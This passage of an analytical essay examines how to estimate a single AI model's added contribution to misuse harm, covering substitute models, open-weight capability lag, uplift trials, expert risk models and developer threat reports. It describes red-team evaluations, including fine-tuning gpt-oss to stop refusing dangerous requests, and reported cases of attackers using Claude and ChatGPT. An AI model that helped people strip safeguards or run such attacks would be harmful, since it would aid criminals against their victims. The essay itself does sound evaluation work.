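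Developers often don't make clear which baseline they use. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies, found them inconsistent about specifying a baseline, and recommended that each company state which kind it uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that surveyed such policies, considers the policies especially valuable for risks where a new model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". "Existing tools" could mean search engines and textbooks, or it could include recent AI models.

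*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that a moving baseline is also weak because developers may withdraw some of the closed models in it. Suppose A is open-weight, and its developer justifies the release by saying that the closed model B is already available, so A adds only 6 successful attacks a year. If B's developer then withdraws B, A will account for 30 a year, and it will be too late to reverse A's release. The document also warns that comparing each new open-weight model with the last one would be "a slippery slope", because small permitted increases can add up over many releases.

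### When the substitute arrives later

A comparable model often arrives some months after the first release, and the effect of the first release then changes. The discussion so far has left out this timing by assuming that B either exists or does not.

Suppose B comes out eight months after A, whatever A's developer does, and attacks are spread evenly over the year. For the first eight months, A adds successes at a rate of 30 a year, or 20 in total. For the remaining four months, it adds them at a rate of 6 a year, or 2 in total. A's release accounts for 22 additional successes in the first year and 6 in each later year. More generally, if B comes out L months after A and within the first year, A accounts for 6 + 2L additional successes in that year.

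The answer also depends on what A's developer might have done instead:

| What A's developer does instead | Successes prevented in the first year | Successes prevented in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Never releases A | 22 | 6 |
| Releases A eight months later, on the same day as B | 20 | 0 |
| Releases A with safeguards that halve what it adds | 11 | 3 |
| Withdraws A after one year | 0 | 6 |

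Delaying A's release until B arrives prevents almost as many attacks in the first year as never releasing A. When a substitute is on the way, most of the early harm from a release comes from attackers getting help sooner. Withdrawing the model after an investigator has counted a year's damage can prevent only a small part of the harm that an earlier delay would have prevented.

The zero in the second row applies if nobody uses the delay. During the months when only selected defenders had Mythos Preview, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Users of GLM-5.3 can't exploit the flaws that software makers fixed in time. The benefit of limiting a release can therefore outlast the head start, if defenders are quick enough. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI doubts that they are. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier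 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware crew, which can change tactics in a week.

### How far open-weight models trail

For a leading closed model, the most important substitute is often the first open-weight model of similar ability, because its developer can't monitor or ban attackers who use it. Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for individual releases on an index of general ability. The research group Epoch AI averages the gap on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of test questions, some public and some private.

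Two estimates are specific to cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the UK institute's own tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index.

| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |
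| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public test questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private test questions | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills, models released up to June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyberattack skills, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

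In the worked example, A would be responsible for 10 additional successes in its first year if the delay were two months, and 26 if it were ten months. The delay is longer when measured on private questions, which suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than on new problems. If so, attackers wait longer for a real substitute than the shorter estimates imply.

It is unclear whether the delay is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the delay on cyberattack skills had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025, but Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability has risen slightly from three months.

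The delay also depends on what the attacker needs. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. So someone who wants a single piece of attack code may find a substitute sooner than someone who wants a model to run a whole operation. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

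All these figures describe levels of ability that open-weight models have already reached. For a closed model that nobody has matched, past delays can only help forecast when open-weight models will catch up. AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For misuse, this matters mainly if someone steals a private model, since customers can't use one.

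For an open-weight release, the relevant delay is the time until the next open-weight model of equal ability. The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available for download on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it still had the highest score of any open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, 337 against 323 for Amazon Ergo. For at least that month, people who wanted a model they could download and run privately had no equal alternative, even though a closed model had reached the same score 64 days before Kimi's release.

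### Releases that hasten other releases

The calculations above assume that B would arrive in month eight with or without A. But A's release might make B arrive sooner, because B's developer hurries to catch up or learns from A.

If B would have come out in month 14 without A's release, then A's release accounts for 43 additional successes over two years instead of 28. The extra 15 come from the six additional months in which attackers have B, which alone adds 30 successes a year. If B would never have existed without A, then A's release accounts for 36 successes a year once both are out, instead of 6, because without it attackers would have neither model. A developer who says "someone else would have released this anyway" is assuming that the other release did not depend on its own.

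One reason to doubt that assumption is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. They need access to the better model to do this. A White House memorandum of April 2026 accused foreign companies of secretly distilling American models, but said the copies do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, and cites the cyberattack skills of GLM-5.1. The news site The Decoder, however, reported that Kimi K3 was far behind leading US models at exploiting software flaws, and suggested distillation as a possible explanation.

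If copies are weak at the skills attackers want, a release only brings forward a poor substitute, and the additional harm is smaller than in the example. Even a good copy does not show how much time the copying saved, because its developer might have reached the same level a little later by other means. The effect of competition is even harder to measure, because leading developers release models so often that one release will usually follow another within weeks, whether or not the first caused the second. Records of planned release dates would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them. Until they do, it makes sense to calculate a model's effect using both the substitute's actual release date and a later one, and to report both results.

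### When another model is a real substitute

Model B may not replace model A for attackers, even if it is available and equally capable. GovAI lists three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing misuse: attackers know about the competitor's model, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing from using both models together. GovAI considers the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The more fully these conditions hold, the more B's existence reduces the harm attributable to A.

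Attackers may not know which model would help them most, and may choose a famous one over a more capable one. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, reports that people use only a few of the many open-weight models, so a capable but obscure model may attract few attackers. In the worked example, suppose only half the attackers know about B. If A did not exist, the 500 who know about B would succeed 25 times and the other 500 would succeed 10 times, or 35 in total. With A, the first group succeeds 28 times and the second 25, or 53 in total. A therefore adds 18 successes a year, three times as many as when everyone knows about B.

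Some criminals clearly know how to find open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have adapted open-weight text models for malicious work. Awareness probably varies between crimes, because groups that already share tools will hear about a new model quickly, while someone acting alone may use the chatbot he already knows.

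Price is unlikely to stop anyone from switching. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was a weaker substitute. On the simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and even then was not among the best models for cyberattacks.

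The other obstacles to switching are harder to put in dollars. GovAI mentions the computing power a model needs and the work of fitting it into existing software, and thinks moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively costly. Interconnects describes users as fairly loyal to the models they have, but it is describing ordinary customers, and a criminal whose account has just been closed has a stronger reason to move. The dating studio described earlier bought access to Claude through resellers even though its product already included another company's language model, which suggests that the other model was not a full replacement for that work.

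The third condition fails when models complement each other. GovAI cites a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt for the finding that models with different strengths can enable more harm together than any one of them alone. The dating studio is a simple example, since it combined Claude, a smaller language model and an image model. In the worked example the effect is mild, because A and B together allow 56 successes and either alone allows 50. If they allowed 90 together, A would add 40 successes with B already available, compared with 30 without B. A moving baseline would then give A a higher marginal risk than a baseline with no AI.

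To measure what A adds to a world that already has B, an evaluator needs to compare people who have both models with people who have only B, because real attackers would not have to give up B to use A. She can easily miss this and instead give A to one group of test subjects and B to another. If both groups did equally well, she might conclude that A adds nothing. In the worked example, she would estimate A's contribution at zero when the true figure is 6, and her estimate would be the same if the true figure were 40.

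## Estimating a model's effect before harm occurs

Before anyone misuses a new model, evaluators can measure how much it helps volunteers, test it against rival models, or ask experts how much it would change each step of an attack. The first two methods measure what people or models can do, so someone still has to estimate how much harm would follow. Expert estimates cover both ability and the resulting harm, but they involve far more guesswork.

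### Trials with and without AI

A randomized trial assigns access to the model by chance, so skilled people are about equally likely to end up in either group. This avoids mistaking attackers' skill for an effect of the model, which can happen when they choose their own tools.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of large language models (LLMs) in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, most of them undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked individually for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet. The researchers also gave 77 participants, chosen at random, the latest models from Anthropic, Google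 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. They blocked AI tools for the other 76.

The researchers chose their main measure in advance: how many people completed three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative risk was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that would fit the data) of 0.24 to 2.62. A true value of 2.62 would mean that 62% of the successes with AI would not have happened without it, while 0.24 would mean that AI prevented about three quarters of the successes people would otherwise have had.

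The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Nine successes are too few to show that the models were useless.

Other measures point to a modest benefit. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate gives an excess fraction, the share of successes that would not have occurred without AI, of 30%, but the interval is also consistent with AI having made no difference or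 having hindered participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids *uplift* as a main term for what such trials measure, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects on work done at a computer. The researchers gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight tests related to biological risk, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several leading models, while others had only the internet. Those with AI did better on seven of the eight tests. On a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for those without AI.

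On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts without it. The time limits favored the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. AI helped on every test but one. For that test, the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task, so the participants without AI already had much of what a model could have found for them.

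### Odds, accuracy and harm

Zhang and colleagues report in their summary that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18% and fits the paper's results of about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. Multiplying the accuracy itself by 4.16 would have given 21%.

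Treating the odds ratio of 4.16 as a relative risk would give an excess fraction of 76%, with a range of 62% to 85%. The correct figure is about 72%, with a range of roughly 59% to 81% if the accuracy without AI was exactly 5%. The error is small here only because correct answers were rare. If novices without AI had got half the questions right, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, and the correct excess fraction would be 38%.

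Of every 100 correct answers that novices gave with AI, about 72 were ones they would have missed with the internet alone. This 72% can't be read as AI's share of the harm from biological attacks, because an attacker would need materials, practical skill and time as well as correct answers. The tests also give no extra weight to the questions that would matter most to an attacker.

The interval may also make the result look more certain than it is. Ten people answered all the questions on six of the eight tests, alternating between working with AI and without it. The design accounts for differences in their ability, but a sample of ten is weak evidence for a claim about novices in general.

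### Why the two trials disagree

The interval for the ratio of success rates is about 2.4 to 5.3 in the computer-based trial and 0.74 to 2.62 in the pooled laboratory estimate. The two intervals barely overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The trials' results most likely differ because they measured different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares them, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A model can fully answer a test question, but it can only describe laboratory work that a person must do by hand. About 80% of Zhang and colleagues' participants with AI asked for direct answers. Both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

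But the laboratory participants also got poor help with some of their on-screen work. For the DNA-assembly task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner than those without it, but requested the right materials about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question.

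Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in performance when novices used models. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. According to the review, people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect, but they could check this only for the cell-growing task, and nearly all their participants were beginners.

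Neither result is a good guide to how much the models of late 2026 would help a determined attacker. Both trials used models from 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating theirs as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants could not study outside the sessions, and many made little use of the models; 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But the organizers made the work easier by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and splitting the project into separate tasks. The limits on participants could lead the trial to underestimate what an attacker could do with a model, and the organizers' help could lead it to overestimate this. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

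### Testing one model instead of several

Neither trial can separate one model's effect from another's. Hong and colleagues' participants could switch among three companies' models, and two new ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available during the trial. Zhang and colleagues recorded that Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a third of all messages, but this count doesn't show which answers affected the results. They deliberately offered several models because real attackers can check one model's answer against another's. Their design is suited to measuring what AI as a whole adds.

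An evaluator can isolate a model's effect by making it the only model that participants may use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a large trial of this type, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The trial compared a single unreleased model against internet access. The organizers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable red teams, made up of volunteers who play attackers. Such a trial can show how much one model adds beyond internet access, but not how much it adds for someone who already has a rival's model.

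Comparing people who have both models with people who have only the rival's would take a very large number of volunteers if the models were close substitutes. In the worked example, model A alone raises the success rate from 2% to 5%. By the standard formula, a trial with about 590 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With model B already available, A raises the rate only from 5% to 5.6%, and a trial would need about 22,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. Evaluators can reduce the number of volunteers needed by using easier tasks or a finer score than success or failure, but a small trial that finds no difference between two models will rarely be good evidence that there is none.

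Small sample sizes also limit cybersecurity trials. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial, conducted for AISI, of how AI affects attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges such as finding and exploiting software flaws, half of them with AI tools. Suppose half the people without AI succeeded on a single yes-or-no outcome. A trial of this size would then have an 80% chance of detecting AI's effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 71%. A smaller effect could still matter a great deal across thousands of attacks.

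### Comparing models on the same tests

Testing models directly is cheaper than recruiting people and makes it easier to compare models. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of this type on its open-weight model gpt-oss. The researchers reasoned that the released version would matter less than what attackers could turn it into, so they trained the model further, first to stop it refusing dangerous requests and then to make it as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars.

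They compared the retrained gpt-oss with a moving baseline of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but mostly by small margins. It clearly outscored the other three on one of OpenAI's four tests, which involves working out why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. It scored slightly above o3 on one of the four tests and below it on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, it scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model.

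In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3. It did no better than o3 on any test, even after the extra training, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI considered the findings when it decided to release the model.

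The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training. An attacker could have retrained those models too, so their scores understate what was already possible. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, which somewhat strengthens the reassuring conclusion. Other limitations could bias the results in either direction. Some results were uncertain by several percentage points, and the researchers compared only test scores, while models may also differ in how easy they are to run or retrain. The researchers also used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a skilled attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

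The comparison with o3 understates how much gpt-oss would add for attackers who can't evade o3's safeguards. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker could get by evading those safeguards. Attackers who couldn't evade them would get much less from o3, but anyone could download gpt-oss and remove its refusals. Other open-weight models are a better baseline for these attackers. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study, too late for SecureBio's tests, so DeepSeek's model was the only open-weight rival in those tests. Wallace and colleagues also advise developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of small advances could eventually add up to a dangerous model.

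Even a precise difference in scores doesn't translate directly into a difference in harm. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level security challenges. An attacker could make that many tries when searching a copy of a program for flaws on their own computer. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention, so the same score implies a much smaller threat there.

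### Which step the model helps with

To estimate harm from ability, an analyst has to consider everything an attack requires. Suppose a break-in takes three steps. The attacker has a 50% chance of getting into a network, then a 10% chance of obtaining attack code that works there, then a 40% chance of avoiding detection long enough to do damage. His overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2%. If a model raises the chance of the middle step from 10% to 25%, the overall chance becomes 5%. The 2% and 5% are the same as the success rates without AI and with A alone in the worked example, so A's excess fraction is again 60%.

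The same amount of help does much less elsewhere in the chain:

| Help from the model | Getting in | Working code | Avoiding detection | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 40% | 2% |
| 15 points on working code | 50% | 25% | 40% | 5% |
| 15 points on getting in | 65% | 10% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 15 points on avoiding detection | 50% | 10% | 55% | 2.75% |
| Getting in becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 40% | 4% |

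Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, raising one step's chance of success raises the overall chance by the same proportion. The attacker already got in half the time, so perfect help with that step can only double his overall chance of success. Perfect help with the code would multiply it by ten, because he managed that step only 10% of the time. If a step already worked 90% of the time, making it certain would raise overall success by only 11%.

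In the laboratory trial, AI seems to have made success at growing cells about 1.25 times as likely, though few people in either group finished the rest of the sequence. If the other steps had stayed equally hard, that help would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one more person among the 77 with AI. But if AI made success at each of the three core tasks 1.42 times as likely, completing all three would be 2.9 times as likely (1.42³). The trial was too small to rule out an effect nearly that large.

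Simple multiplication can give the wrong estimate when a model changes who reaches the next step. Suppose the model gets all 1,000 attackers into a network instead of 500, but the additional 500 are beginners with only a 2% chance of obtaining working code. Sixty attackers would then have working code, 50 from the original group and 10 beginners, and 24 would succeed. The table's last row shows 40 because it is calculated as if the beginners were as skilled as everyone else.

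An attacker may have another way past the obstacle. Suppose he can buy working code with a 30% chance of success, independently of whether he can write it. His chance of getting code by either route is then 37% without the model and 47.5% with it. The model now raises his overall chance of success from 7.4% to 9.5%, so its excess fraction is 22% instead of 60%, even though it helps him write code as much as before.

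Another way to find the step that matters is to compare the resources each step takes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes 2025 work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of attackers using AI. They defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least a tenth of an attack's total resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. Criminals may also attempt an attack more often when it takes fewer resources, an effect that a chain of success rates leaves out.

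### Estimating a whole attack with experts

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025) applies the same arithmetic to detailed scenarios. Analysts choose a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack, then estimate the yearly damage without AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, Murray and colleagues assumed 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year.

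An expert reviews each of these baselines. To check that reviewers would notice bad numbers, the team sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one test of one reviewer, and an expert may be better at spotting planted errors than honest mistakes.

The team then estimates the same factors with AI. It asks experts how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step of the attack with an imaginary model that can solve a certain task from a standard test and all the easier ones. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them. Once they have done this for tasks of increasing difficulty, an analyst can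 use a new model's test results to find the matching estimates.

A Bayesian network combines the answers. It is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on others, with probabilities attached. The network starts with the model's test results. The chance of completing each step depends on those results and on success at the previous step, which accounts for some attackers being more likely to get through than others. Where either of two techniques would be enough, the network combines their chances as in the example above of writing and buying code. A computer then draws random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

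Murray and colleagues applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using the abilities of the best models in October 2025. Expected damage rose in seven of them. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI can write personalized messages and research victims. The team did not find that AI consistently helped weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell. Part of the reasoning was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that some of the ranges with AI left out the rare, very damaging outcomes that the ranges without AI had included, which lowered the average even where nobody had given a good reason for a decrease. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence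 that AI makes such attacks less damaging.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced most of these estimates by simulating five experts for all nine scenarios. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Nine human experts also estimated one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. In that scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of completing a step were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large, so the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

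Even within one group, the estimates are very uncertain. With AI, the simulated experts' estimates of yearly damage from the ransomware scenario ran from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th, almost 200 times as much. The estimates are also out of date, because they predate Claude Mythos Preview. Murray and colleagues also prepared estimates for a model that could solve every task in their two tests, and these were much higher.

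Murray and colleagues made two simplifying assumptions that probably raise their estimates. They assumed that attackers could use a model's full abilities despite its safeguards, and that defenders did not improve their security in response to AI. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which might be low for a closed model with strong safeguards and would be close to 100% for an open-weight model.

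The larger difficulty for a single model is that the method's baseline contains no AI. An analyst could instead run the network twice, once with the best rival model's test results and once with the new model's, and take the difference between the two estimates. But two models with the same test results would get the same estimate, so the difference would be zero even if attackers gained from having both.

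Trials could replace some of the guesswork. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how Halstead and Righetti estimated how much AI would raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. They started from a hypothetical trial result in which AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesize a virus as complex as influenza. A real trial could measure that increase, but someone would still have to judge how many such people would attempt an attack, how often they would be caught, and how far the disease would spread.

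No trial can measure how many people would decide to attack because of a model, since the organizers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt. Experts therefore have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts, and these are among the factors on which Murray and colleagues' human experts disagreed most.

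## Estimating a model's share after misuse has occurred

Most of the public evidence about past misuse comes from threat reports, in which AI developers describe cases they have detected. These reports contain far more about how people used a model than about what those people would have done without it.

### What Anthropic's cases show

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the extra harm that AI caused, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. The report's cases suggest that speed means how fast attackers work, scale means how many targets they reach, and depth means how far they get into each target. All three describe the attacker's work, not the harm that followed.

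In one of the cases, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026, tracking 42 targets and getting inside at least 14. There is no doubt that the attacker used Claude to develop and debug code that exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs websites. The attacker broke into at least four sites with this code. The scale of the campaign is also good evidence that AI sped up the work. Anthropic says that even a year earlier such a campaign would have required many skilled operators.

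That comparison supports a large effect of AI, but it provides little evidence about Claude in particular, because by 2026 the attacker could have turned to other models. The attack software already checked findings from several of them.

The evidence that an operator depended on the model seems stronger in an operation aimed at Uyghur fighters in Syria. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic tried to recruit people who could report on the fighters. Claude drafted messages in the Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived and criticized the operator's approach. The operator probably couldn't have held those conversations alone. But an organization that offers to pay informants can also pay an interpreter, so Claude's help may have been merely convenient for the operator's employer. Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to spy.

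Speed is the best-documented effect in the attacks by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

How much harm the extra speed causes depends on how quickly defenders notice the attack. Suppose a company's security staff notice an intruder after ten hours. An attacker who needs three hours to copy the files gets all of them, while one who needs 30 hours gets a third. If the staff take a week to notice, both attackers get everything and the speed adds nothing to this victim's loss, though the faster attacker can move on to the next victim sooner. Anthropic doesn't report how long the victims' staff would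 have taken to notice a slower attack. It says that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely novel technique, and that humans directed every step of several of the most serious ones.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, which probably makes the typical effect look larger than it is. If a model adds nothing in 90 of 100 detected cases and $1 million of damage in each of the other ten, a report on only those ten would give an average of $1 million, although the average over all 100 is $100,000.

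Anthropic has also analyzed a wider sample, the 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, but found that the catalogue has no entries for the behaviors that distinguish the most dangerous attackers, such as letting AI run an attack without human intervention. The sample gives a better idea of what banned users ask for, but it includes no estimate of what they would have achieved without Claude.

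### Reports that find a small effect

A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comes closer to a real counterfactual. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. ChatGPT's help with planning was therefore probably not necessary for the campaign. AI in general may still have been necessary, since the wider effort also used Chinese models run on the operators' own computers. No one knows whether the campaign would have worked better with ChatGPT's plan.

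OpenAI also concluded that AI-generated content was not decisive in how well the operations in that report did. In a campaign linked to Rybar, a Russian network of social media accounts, some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because the accounts that posted them differed in popularity. But ChatGPT generated every post in the batch, so the comparison can't show how many views the campaign would have had without ChatGPT.

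The size of an influence campaign is also a poor measure of a model's part in it. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community, to 6. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research center. OpenAI rated it 5, the first campaign it had disrupted at that level. Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to make fake leaked documents, but much of what the center published seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and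 Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

A French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic rated the campaign only 2 because it found little sign of real readers. Claude produced much of the agency's content, but there was little harm to attribute. The Russian campaign, by contrast, may have caused a good deal of harm, with ChatGPT responsible for only a small part of it.

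Google's judgments have changed over time. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a shift from using AI for productivity to deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware. In February 2026, Google had still not seen state-backed hackers or propagandists gain "breakthrough capabilities", according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first case in which Google believed criminals had used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown flaw. It also reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of prompts to analyze known flaws and test attack code. Google judged that the resulting collection would be impractical to manage without AI. It still saw no breakthrough in propaganda.

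"Breakthrough" is a demanding standard. If AI had raised the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 by 10%, it would account for about $1.9 billion of the $20.9 billion total, even if it gave no criminal a new ability.

A small observed effect can also mean that the developer acted in time. Anthropic found that most of the propaganda it detected drew little or no genuine response, but in several cases it had banned the operators before they could build an audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful spread of a Chinese campaign against American data centers beyond the campaign's own activity. Such results fairly measure the harm that occurred, but they probably understate the harm the same people would have done with uninterrupted access.

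### Which way the records mislead

A developer's records have no comparison group, so counting every recorded case as harm the model caused pushes the estimate up. Other gaps in the records can push it up or down.

When attackers use several models, adding up developers' reports counts the same harm more than once. In the worked example, if every attacker used both A and B, each developer could list all 56 successful attacks. The lists would total 112 attacks, twice the number that occurred and about three times the 36 that AI added. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the use of several models as increasingly common.

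When a campaign uses several companies' models, a company that sees only its own records can underestimate its model's part. One Russian campaign used ChatGPT to write prompts that seem to have been meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts, but the finished videos would have appeared only in the other companies' records.

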